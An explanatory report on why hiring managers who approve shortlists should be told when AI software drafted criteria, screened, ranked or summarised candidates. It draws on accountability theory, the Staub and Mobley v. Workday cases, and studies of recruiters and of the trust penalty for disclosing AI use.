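# Telling accountable decision-makers when AI shaped a shortlist or recommendation

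## How AI shapes a shortlist before a manager approves it

In hiring, employers use artificial intelligence (AI) software to write job adverts, compare applications with the job's requirements, rank applicants and summarise interviews. A person usually still approves the result. In a company, this is most often the manager of the team with the vacancy, who has the authority to accept or refuse a candidate and must answer for the choice. The approving manager is an accountable decision-maker, as are judges who sign orders and clinicians who act on a program's advice.

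A manager can approve a shortlist without knowing that software helped shape it. How much that matters depends on what the software did, and it is often in use before anyone has applied.

### One vacancy, from job description to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. Suppose a company needs a payroll analyst and receives 400 applications. The company and its numbers are fictional, but researchers have described the uses of AI in this example.

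In job design, the approving manager tells a recruiter what the analyst will do. An AI tool transcribes the conversation and drafts a job description, interview questions and a rubric for scoring answers. (Some of the 22 US recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed work this way.) The draft lists a payroll certificate that the manager never mentioned. The recruiter leaves it in, and 140 people will later lose their chance at the job because of it.

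Recruiters find applicants, a step called sourcing, by advertising the vacancy or by looking for suitable people who have not applied. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm where a matching tool compares the people in the firm's database with the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list.

Screening at the payroll company starts with hard requirements. The application form asks about the certificate. Software rejects the 140 applicants who answer no, and nobody at the company opens their applications.

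The remaining 260 receive a score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out how this works. Software first parses each CV: it extracts structured facts, such as employers, dates and qualifications, from free text. It then turns the extracted text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the same with the job description. A common score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

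cos(a, j) = (a · j) / (‖a‖ ‖j‖),

where a stands for the applicant and j for the job. The value approaches 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. Other systems skip this calculation, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rates the applicant directly.

A high cosine score means that a CV resembles the job description. It doesn't measure whether the applicant would be good at payroll, and someone who describes the right experience in unusual words may well score lower. Parsing mistakes also carry through to the score. If the parser misreads the dates of a job, the system credits the applicant with too few years of experience, and no one can detect the error from the score.

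The recruiter has time to read only the top 25 CVs. Although the software only ranked the other 235 applicants, they are in effect rejected, just like the applicants without a certificate. Where the cut falls often depends more on recruiters' schedules than on merit. *Better Together* (2025), which reports experiments with AI interviews, describes a hiring process in which recruiters had no fixed rule for choosing people and the number they shortlisted varied with the interview slots available.

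AI can conduct an interview or take notes while a person asks the questions. In *Better Together*, applicants spoke to an AI interviewer before any recruiter reviewed them, and the recruiter could then receive a report on the conversation. The payroll recruiter interviews eight people herself and has software condense each transcript into half a page. She picks three finalists, and the software drafts a paragraph recommending each of them. She edits the paragraphs lightly and sends them to the manager.

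The manager interviews the three and makes one of them an offer.

The other 397 applicants, the rejected pool, left the process before the approving manager saw a shortlist. A person read the CVs of only 22 of them. Software excluded 140 and ranked the remaining 235 too low for the recruiter to reach in the time available, so their CVs went unread.

A manager who sees just the shortlist can correct only one kind of mistake. They can reject a weak finalist after an interview, but if the best payroll analyst who applied was ranked 26th and left off the list, the manager would not know. Similarly, a manager who reads a half-page summary of an interview cannot tell what the rest of the transcript contained.

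Some managers can open the full list of applicants in the company's recruitment system, and in a small firm the manager may do the recruiting alone. No survey measures how many approving managers see only the finalists. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* describes one firm where recruiters present a final list to the client with the vacancy, but it is based on three interviews, two with recruiters and one with a software developer. A better reason to expect that many managers see only the finalists is that a shortlist is meant to save them from reading the other applications.

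### Who controls the tools and who can inspect them

At least four parties helped shape the payroll shortlist: the vendor that built the tools, the human resources (HR) department, the recruiter and the manager. Under EU law, the vendor is the "provider" of an AI system and the employer that uses it is the "deployer".

The vendor designs the scoring method. The employer chooses the vendor and the settings, such as the hard requirements and any minimum score. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed the research and regulation on this division of labour. They found that employers cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms and often receive only a high-level summary of how a tool works, while vendors see little of how their tools perform once an employer has set them up. The parts of a tool may also come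 from different companies. A parser that shows no bias by itself can still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a certain ranking algorithm and cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party sees enough to check the whole system.

HR often has less say than its formal role in the process implies, even though it might seem the natural place for someone to hold the full picture. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a survey of HR staff by SHRM, their US professional association, found that 52% of organisations did not involve HR in their overall AI strategy, either directly or through a joint team. Legal and compliance departments most often led AI governance.

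The recruiter therefore becomes the manager's main source of information about the tools. She knows which ones she opened and what she asked them to do. She may have no idea why the scoring tool put one applicant above another, and she may not think of the form that rejected 140 people as AI at all. (If the form only checks a yes-or-no answer, it is a simple rule. The AI involvement lies further back, in the draft that made the certificate a requirement.)

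The tools also differ in how much they can do without the recruiter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, sorts them by the highest permission they have in the workflow: to observe, recommend, prepare or execute. A score that the recruiter consults is a recommendation. A rejection email that the recruiter must click to send is preparation, and one that goes out automatically is execution. The review separately records whether a person makes the final employment decision, and it has a category for systems that automate an intermediate decision. Recording this separately is useful because an employer can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision even when software turns away a third of the applicants at the start.

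### How common AI screening is

Good figures on AI screening alone are scarce. The closest recent figure comes from a December 2025 SHRM survey, in which 27% of HR professionals said their organisation used AI in recruiting and 39% said it used AI somewhere in HR. Recruiting includes scheduling and advertising as well as screening, so the share that screens with AI is probably below 27%. SHRM (2026), in a recap of a March forum on the findings, does list résumé screening among the common uses, though. SHRM did not weight the answers to represent employers in general, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

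Large employers are more likely to use AI in HR. In the SHRM survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff did so, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports the same pattern for AI use in any business function. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Because large employers fill more jobs, the share of applicants who encounter AI during hiring is likely to be higher than the share of employers who use it.

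For the UK, CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026), a survey report by the professional body for HR, supported by the recruitment company Omni RMS, describes adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited". Its key findings include no figure for AI screening. Together, these sources describe a practice that is well established among big employers but still a minority one overall.

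### What it means to tell the manager

AI involvement means any step at which an AI system sets criteria, excludes, scores or ranks options, or summarises or drafts material for the decision-maker. The payroll vacancy had several such steps. A program that only finds a free meeting room does not count, because it does not change anything the manager later relies on.

A recommendation's provenance is the record of which people and systems produced it, and by what steps. Upward disclosure means telling the accountable decision-maker about AI involvement before they decide. An employer can have either without the other. The recruitment system may log every score and exclusion while nobody shows the log to the manager, or a recruiter may tell the manager that AI was used but have no record to support it.

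Three other practices are also called transparency, but none of them guarantees that the manager knows AI shaped the shortlist. One is candidate notice, which tells job applicants that an employer uses AI. Regulators have paid it a good deal of attention. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, told employers to inform candidates better about automated decisions. An employer might do this with a sentence on its careers page, which the approving manager may never read.

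Employers and vendors also publish general information about hiring systems. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. An audit can show how a tool treated groups of applicants over a period, but the payroll manager cannot learn from it whether the recruiter used the tool for this vacancy or where she set the cutoff for the shortlist.

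The last of the three is explaining a model's output, such as why one applicant scored 0.81 and another 0.64. Researchers have built many techniques for this, but these help only people who already know there was a score.

Telling decision-makers about AI's role matters most where software counts as decision support, meaning that it advises a person who formally makes the decision. This arrangement relies on that person to catch the software's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, makes them less likely to do so. Not knowing that AI was involved also makes errors harder to catch, because a manager who believes the recruiter wrote the interview summary will trust it as the work of someone who was at the interview.

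Employers and regulators usually invoke the standard of meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The precise legal tests differ between jurisdictions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, sets two conditions for being able to intervene. The overseer must understand enough to recognise that something needs correcting and must have the control to correct it. It warns that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing. The payroll manager has the authority to refuse all three finalists, but has no information about the 397 others that would give a reason to do so.

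A disclosure can close more or less of that gap, depending on what it contains. At a minimum, the recruiter can say that AI was used. The manager then knows to ask questions, but can't tell from that statement alone whether the software shaped the shortlist or only corrected the spelling in the advert.

A fuller disclosure lists where AI was used: an AI draft introduced the certificate requirement, the form then rejected 140 people for lacking it, software ranked the other 260, the recruiter read the top 25, and the interview summaries are machine-written. The manager can then decide what to check. They might drop the certificate requirement and ask for the 140 to be reconsidered, or compare one full interview transcript with its summary.

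The hardest thing to disclose is how far the manager can rely on the output. Suppose the recruiter draws 50 CVs at random from the 235 she did not read and finds six that belonged in the top 25. At that rate of 12%, the unread group would contain about 28 suitable people, more than the number she read. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin around that estimate, but even at the low end, the manager would know that the ranking misses good applicants.

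Employers will find this last kind of information, about reliability, the hardest to get. The recruiter can report from memory that she used AI, and she can use the system's logs to say where. Reliability has to be tested, and the vendor's own tests may not cover what the manager needs to know. Zhao and Wei point out that measures of ranking quality assess the order of a list but not whether the underlying evidence is true. A vendor could therefore report excellent results for its matching tool while the manager still doesn't know whether the half-page summary of a finalist's interview matches what the finalist said.

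## Why the person who approves should be told

The argument for telling approving managers about AI involvement has five steps:

1. Whoever approves a decision must be able to explain and justify it.
2. To do so, they must know how the recommendation in front of them came about.
3. AI advice fails in ways that call for different checks from a colleague's advice.
4. A manager who doesn't know about the AI cannot choose those checks.
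5. Undisclosed AI involvement therefore leaves the manager answerable for something they could not examine.

Step 5 describes a bad position for a manager to be in. To conclude that someone ought to tell the manager, we must also assume that an organisation shouldn't make people answer for what they had no chance to examine if it could easily give them that chance. Few people would reject this, and the payroll recruiter could do her part in a short email. The first four steps are more open to dispute than this assumption.

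### What it takes to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" can mean anything from honest to well run.

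The payroll manager could have to answer to several forums. A director may ask why the new analyst struggles with the job. HR may ask why all three finalists came from the same two employers. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, a lawyer may question the manager about the shortlist. Bovens wrote about public bodies, but his definition fits these cases too.

He divides giving an account into three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum asks questions, and then it judges. A manager who knows nothing about the software can complete the first stage by saying that they interviewed three people and picked the best. It is harder to answer when the forum asks why the advert required a certificate or why those three people were chosen for interview. The manager can only reply that the recruiter sent them, which is true but justifies very little.

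Step 2 requires managers to know which criteria produced a shortlist, who or what applied them, and whether a person checked the result. They don't need to be able to explain how software turns a CV into a vector. Similarly, managers rely on references without knowing how a former employer formed an opinion, but they know that they are reading a reference and who wrote it.

Bovens points out that people who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance. A manager who expects to defend a shortlist has a reason to look for its weaknesses before approving it, as long as they have some idea where those weaknesses might be.

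Moral philosophy offers separate support for step 2. On most accounts, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The second requirement, called the knowledge condition, goes back to Aristotle, who argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people do not act voluntarily when they act in ignorance of the circumstances. The software left only a few of the 400 applicants within the recruiter's reach, but the payroll manager thinks they are hiring the best of all 400.

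The words "should have known" limit this excuse. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves, as when someone does harm while drunk. A manager who has heard that the company bought ranking software but prefers not to ask about it is in a similar position. As AI becomes more common in recruitment, fewer managers will be able to say they had no reason to ask.

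### Blame without control

People often blame whoever was closest to a failure without asking what that person knew or controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

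One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but argues that this explanation leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had put off dealing with a recurring blockage, and the regulators who tolerated poor maintenance.

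She finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they failed to recover from a stall. American news coverage focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

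Three good finalists reassure the payroll manager just as a full tank reassured the reactor operators, but neither shows what has gone wrong elsewhere. However, Elish studied public blame after accidents, mostly in the United States. She expects crumple zones to form after highly publicised events, whereas a bad shortlist may never be noticed.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that employers face a similar mismatch in law, because discrimination law assumes an employer controls hiring from end to end, which is no longer true of employers who rely on vendors' tools. Their argument concerns companies, but inside a company, the manager who signed off on the hire is probably the easiest person to identify.

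### Why AI advice needs different checks

Recruiters make mistakes too. They get tired, misremember interviews and favour people who remind them of themselves. Step 3 depends only on software and recruiters making different kinds of mistakes, so that a check that catches one kind can miss the other. It would hold even if software were no worse than a recruiter.

A manager who doubts a recruiter's opinion of a finalist can ask what the finalist said about moving a company to a new payroll system. A recruiter who conducted the interview may remember, or may admit that she doesn't. If software wrote the summary and she only skimmed it, her answer may just repeat the summary. The manager then needs to read the transcript, because a language model asked to explain its own rating can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the rating.

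Software errors also spread differently from human ones. A recruiter who misreads the dates on one CV harms one applicant, whereas a parser that cannot handle a certain date format will make the same mistake with every CV that uses it. Rereading the finalists' CVs won't reveal this if none of the affected applicants became finalists, but checking a sample of rejected CVs might.

Some causes of error would not occur to a manager. In studies that Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed, video-analysis systems changed applicants' personality scores in response to headscarves and background objects. A manager who has worked with a recruiter for years may have a fair idea of her prejudices, but is unlikely to wonder whether a bookshelf affected the ranking. Long experience with a tool is also a weaker guide than with a colleague, because vendors update parsers, retrain models and adjust thresholds.

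Step 3 is stronger for some uses than others. If machine-written summaries became more accurate than recruiters' notes, a manager who knew the source might reasonably check them less, but the source should still affect how the manager checks them.

Could a manager avoid the problem in step 4 by running every check every time? They would have to read all the transcripts, sample the rejected CVs, question each requirement and interview the recruiter about her methods. This could take days and would defeat the purpose of a shortlist. Managers have to choose what to check, and they will choose badly if they misunderstand where the shortlist came from. (Knowing doesn't guarantee a good check either. Experiments show that people often follow faulty advice even when they know it came from AI.)

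### "The manager is accountable anyway"

One objection is that what the manager knew makes no difference. Bovens describes a hierarchical form of accountability in which the person at the top answers to outsiders for everything that happens below. A minister may have to resign over a blunder they first read about in a newspaper. By the same reasoning, a hiring manager should be treated no more gently.

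In the hierarchy Bovens describes, superiors can call their subordinates to account and find out what happened, but a hiring manager can do this only if they know there is something to ask about. This is a reason to tell them even if, judged by consequences alone, perhaps they shouldn't be told. Someone who will take the blame regardless also has more reason to want the information early, so strict accountability strengthens the case for disclosure. Bovens notes that hierarchical accountability raises moral objections when a forum imposes sanctions, and he considers it morally more adequate to judge individuals by what they contributed.

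The case for telling the manager is harder to make if the company, rather than the manager, should give the account. Under what Bovens calls corporate accountability, a court can hold an organisation responsible without working out which employee did what, so perhaps HR can explain the shortlist and the manager doesn't have to. This seems right for some questions. A lawyer who wants to know how the vendor tested its model, for example, should ask HR or the vendor. But the manager is the last person who can refuse the finalists or reopen the search before the company makes an offer, and HR's knowledge doesn't help with that decision if it stays in HR.

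### "Disclosure gives the manager someone else to blame"

Once a manager has been told that software ranked the applicants, saying that "the system" chose the finalists is a poor excuse for approving them without checking, because the manager can no longer claim ignorance.

The employer might also use disclosure to shift blame onto the manager. Suppose HR adds a line to every shortlist saying that AI may have contributed to it, but gives managers no access to the rejected applications and no time to review them. HR can then cite that line if a hire goes wrong.

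Elish's comparison of cases suggests that this is a real risk. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, so the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The press blamed the computer. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and they received much of the blame. Elish also attributes the difference to timing, since months of inquiry had already pointed to the Therac-25's manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. Still, telling a manager only that AI was involved could move them from the technicians' position to the operators', where they could be blamed for problems they lack the information or authority to fix.

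Saying nothing might then protect the manager but harm the applicants, because nobody would look for the software's mistakes. It would be better to tell managers and give them the time and access they need to act on the information.

### "AI is a tool like a spreadsheet"

Some people see no reason to disclose the use of AI, since recruiters don't announce that they sorted applicants in a spreadsheet. They are right about many uses. For example, a manager gains nothing useful from knowing that software corrected the spelling in an advert.

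Comparing a language model to a spreadsheet works less well for ranking. A recruiter who sorts a spreadsheet chooses the column, and anyone who opens the file can see what she did, but a language model that rates applicants may apply criteria that nobody wrote down. The manager needs to know about hidden criteria whether or not AI is involved, including a spreadsheet formula that removes everyone without a certificate.

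This suggests a threshold: disclose AI involvement when knowing about it would change what a careful approver checks.

A little arithmetic makes the threshold more precise. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the approver's estimate of the chance that there is a serious mistake which the check would catch, and *L* the loss if the mistake gets through. The check is worth making when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to compare an interview summary with the transcript, and missing a serious mistake would be as bad as losing five hours (300 minutes). The check is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious mistake is above 20/300, or about 7%. A manager who thinks the recruiter wrote the summary from her own notes might put that chance at 2% and skip the check. On learning that software wrote it and the recruiter edited it lightly, the manager might raise the estimate to 10% and open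 the transcript. Learning that software only corrected the spelling would leave the estimate at 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that disclosure matters when it moves the manager's estimate across the threshold for checking.

The loss *L* should include harm to applicants. A manager who counts only their own wasted time will set *L* too low, since the person rejected bears most of the harm from a wrongful rejection.

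The threshold refers to a *careful* approver so that a recruiter can't justify withholding information by saying that this particular manager never checks anything. If good evidence showed that a tool was unusually reliable, learning about the tool could justify dropping a check, which would also be a reason to disclose it.

In the payroll vacancy, the AI-drafted certificate requirement, the ranking with its cutoff at 25 and the machine-written interview summaries all meet the threshold. A recruiter might struggle to judge this afresh for every vacancy, so an employer would do better to decide in advance which uses count.

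### A biased report and an unbiased approver

American courts had to consider approvers who relied on tainted advice well before AI recruitment became common. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned Vincent Staub, a hospital employee and military reservist. According to the legal news site Mondaq's summary of the trial evidence, Staub's immediate supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his service and deliberately scheduled him for weekend work when he had military training, and her own supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, shared her hostility. The hospital disciplined Staub for insubordination, largely because of Mulally's allegations. After another alleged incident, the vice president of human resources, Buck, fired him.

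Staub relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor uses an unbiased decision-maker to get an employee fired. He did not accuse Buck of bias. The theory is named after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire and takes them, leaving the cat with a burned paw.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. Employer Law Report (2011) explains that the appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice. The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court 8–0, although SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* notes that two of the justices did not support the majority's reasoning.

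Under the Court's test, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, an employer is liable if three things are true. A supervisor acted out of hostility to military service, intended the act to harm the employee's position, and thereby proximately caused the final decision. (A proximate cause is one close enough to the outcome for the law to attach responsibility to it.)

The hospital argued that Buck's own investigation should clear it, but the Court refused to make that a general rule. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion drew on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which an earlier act can still be a cause even when a later decision-maker uses judgement. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test for Cat's Paw Discrimination* explains that a biased report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal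 was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed and, according to Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet*, thought that an independent investigation should protect the employer. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether a flaw in the jury instructions required a new trial.

The Court's reasoning about causation applies fairly well to a shortlist. A manager who reads three AI-drafted recommendations and agrees with them has used their own judgement, but the drafts may still have caused the decision. To check whether the choice holds up without the drafts, the manager has to go back to the transcripts and CVs, and must know which documents AI drafted in order to set them aside. Buck at least knew that supervisors had made allegations against Staub, whereas the payroll manager may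 not know that software wrote anything.

The analogy fails on intent. Staub's case depended on evidence that his supervisors were hostile to his military service and wanted him fired, and a ranking model has no such motives. If a recruiter deliberately set the software to exclude reservists, a court could probably treat it as her instrument, since the intent would be hers. But when an unfair ranking results from bad data or poor design, there may be no hostile supervisor for the doctrine to apply to. *Staub* also decided when an employer is liable, not whether someone like Buck deserves personal blame.

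### When software takes part in the decision

A different doctrine, called disparate impact, covers harm that nobody intended. Under it, an apparently neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The best-known lawsuit testing this doctrine on AI hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of HR software, in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours of applying, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He originally alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies discrimination. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company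 said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact to proceed. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, she reasoned that Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's AI tools participate in hiring decisions. His lawyers argue that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use it. At that stage of a US lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Lin had not found that the tools discriminated or that they worked as Mobley described. Even so, she rejected the idea that a vendor has no part in a hiring decision just because a person at another company formally makes it.

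In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, so other applicants aged 40 and over could join. She held that differences in how employers used the tools did not prevent a collective action at such an early stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. By October 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined.

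In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a broader class action covering race, sex, age and disability. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers at Duane Morris, describes the statistics in the request. Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. Gaps like these are very unlikely to be chance, but the figures don't measure how large the differences in rejection rates are, because with enough applications even a small difference can produce a high number. They also don't establish that the software caused the differences.

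Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's report on the two filings, gives the company's main arguments. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. By mid-November, Lin had not ruled on either request, and no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. A hearing was due on 9 March 2027.

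Mobley's case is against the vendor, Workday, so its outcome wouldn't settle what employers should tell their managers. But the dispute shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what the software did. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. According to Workday, 112 of the employers involved had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants described the same rejections and silence from both groups. An approving manager at one of those companies might not be able to tell from the shortlist whether their employer had switched on such a feature. If Workday is right that hiring managers made the decisions, some may have rejected applicants without knowing whether the software had scored them.

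## What recruiters pass on to hiring managers, and why AI use goes unmentioned

Hiring managers depend mainly on recruiters to learn how software affected a shortlist, but recruiters don't always volunteer this information. Interviews suggest that many recruiters don't think of the software as having decided anything, and experiments suggest that people think less of coworkers who admit to using AI.

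### The New York University interviews

Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed the 22 US recruiting professionals about generative AI, the kind that writes and summarises text, to learn how much control they felt they had over their decisions. The researchers messaged 560 people they found through active job adverts on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. The other three participants were a professional acquaintance and two people who came through referrals. All 22 had used generative AI in hiring, in their current job or in one they had left within the previous eight months.

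The interviews took place over video and lasted about an hour. The researchers asked people to reconstruct their most recent hire, since a specific case is easier to remember accurately than a general habit. They then coded the transcripts, which means tagging passages with labels such as "deference to AI". They began with 14 labels from earlier research, added 67 after reading two transcripts closely, and reduced the total to 54. To see whether different readers applied the labels in the same way, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They reached 0.80.

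The 22 people interviewed may not be representative, even though agreement between coders was good. Only 3.4% of those contacted on LinkedIn gave an interview, and recruiters who felt uneasy about their use of AI may have been less likely to reply. Everyone worked in the United States and described events from memory, and three people withheld details because of company policy. The interviews can show that a practice exists and how recruiters explain it, but not how common it is.

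Recruiters overwhelmingly said they controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment insisted that his company used AI for no "real decisions in hiring". Yet his team had AI turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics, and he said the team didn't have to change the results much. Another recruiter described her screening tool as a filter that saved her time. She trusted it enough not to double-check whom it had filtered out.

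Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes the criteria and information people use to decide, while each use looks like minor clerical help. Some participants set firm limits. One didn't trust AI at all for screening, and another wanted none of it in interviews. But a recruiter in her first years of work couldn't think of any task she should keep AI out of.

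### From the recruiter's screen to the manager's file

One recruiter used a note-taking program called Crisp in all his interviews. It recorded and transcribed each conversation, and he could ask its chatbot to summarise the candidate's answers. He put the summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcript remained available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it.

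At another company, an AI agent (software that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one) screened applicants and approved 15% of them. A senior recruiter said she could move this group to the next interview "almost blindly", because the bot had approved them. In the payroll vacancy, 15% would be 60 of the 400 applicants. She still felt in control, because she saw herself as responsible for the outcome and believed the bot did only what she told it. If her manager asked who had screened the applicants, she could say in good faith that she had.

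The director who denied using AI for real decisions also told the researchers that his team had evaluated candidates with an AI-generated rubric they hadn't reviewed. One item didn't belong, but nobody noticed because it was about seventh on the list. Staff later asked him whether they should have asked candidates about it, and he had to tell them that it should never have been in the rubric. Surati and colleagues say the mistake led to inappropriate rankings.

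Nobody on that team could have told the manager about the bad item, since nobody had seen it. But they could have said that AI drafted the rubric and that no one had checked it. That would have been useful because the hiring manager knows the job better than the recruiters do and might have spotted an irrelevant criterion in a minute.

A manager can't always rely on the candidate's CV either. One participant had seen recruiters use AI to edit applicants' CVs to make them look more presentable, and said this backfired when the applicant came across differently in the interview. The manager might then be checking an AI-written summary against a CV that AI has also edited.

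Surati and colleagues did not measure whether anyone told the managers about any of this. Their interview guide includes a question about how recruiters explain their choices to managers when AI has played a part, but they report no answers. Some managers probably knew a little, since at the director's company, for example, the software transcribed conversations that included the hiring manager.

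The interviews support the narrower inference that someone who thinks of software as a filter or a note-taker has no reason to report it and may not be hiding anything. This is a problem for any policy that asks recruiters to disclose AI involvement when it would change what a careful approver checks, because recruiters must first notice the involvement and see that it matters. One participant said she probably used AI more than she realised.

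### What admitting AI use costs

Other recruiters know that AI did much of the work. They may not mention it because they expect their manager to think less of them, and research suggests they are often right.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, on how people react when someone discloses that they used AI for a task. Disclosure consistently reduced trust in that person. The participants included hiring managers, students, legal analysts and investors, according to Schilke and Reimann's article for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire* gives the drop in trust as 16% among students and 18% among investors.

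Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was greater when someone else exposed the AI use. General dislike of algorithms can't explain all of this. According to reading notes on the paper by Glessmer (2025), people trusted a person who disclosed AI help less than they trusted an AI system doing the task alone.

In a later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen applicants and draw up shortlists. When asked, 76 (58%) said they had concerns about the social appropriateness of her disclosure. The study had no comparison group, and the answers suggest that many people objected to her using ChatGPT rather than to her mentioning it.

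In their explanations, some called the practice unusual, some thought she was avoiding effort, and others called it insincere. One person complained that many applicants would be screened out before she had given them any attention. That is a fair description of the rejected pool, and a hiring manager should have the same worry. A loss of trust after disclosure can therefore be a reasonable response to learning how little a person has checked, rather than prejudice.

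Schilke and Reimann then ran an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. One group saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the other saw only a loading wheel, with no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.87, but a replication found the same pattern. Still, a dismissal letter is more personal than an interview summary, and these participants were judging someone senior to them, whereas a recruiter usually discloses AI use to the hiring manager whose vacancy she is filling.

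*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) looks at judgements of ability and effort rather than trust. The researchers ran four experiments with 4,439 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those in the AI group expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used. The Lowdown Blog's *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers* (2025) reports that this included telling managers.

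The second experiment tested whether such fears were justified. Reif and her coauthors gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. Participants rated the employees who had AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others.

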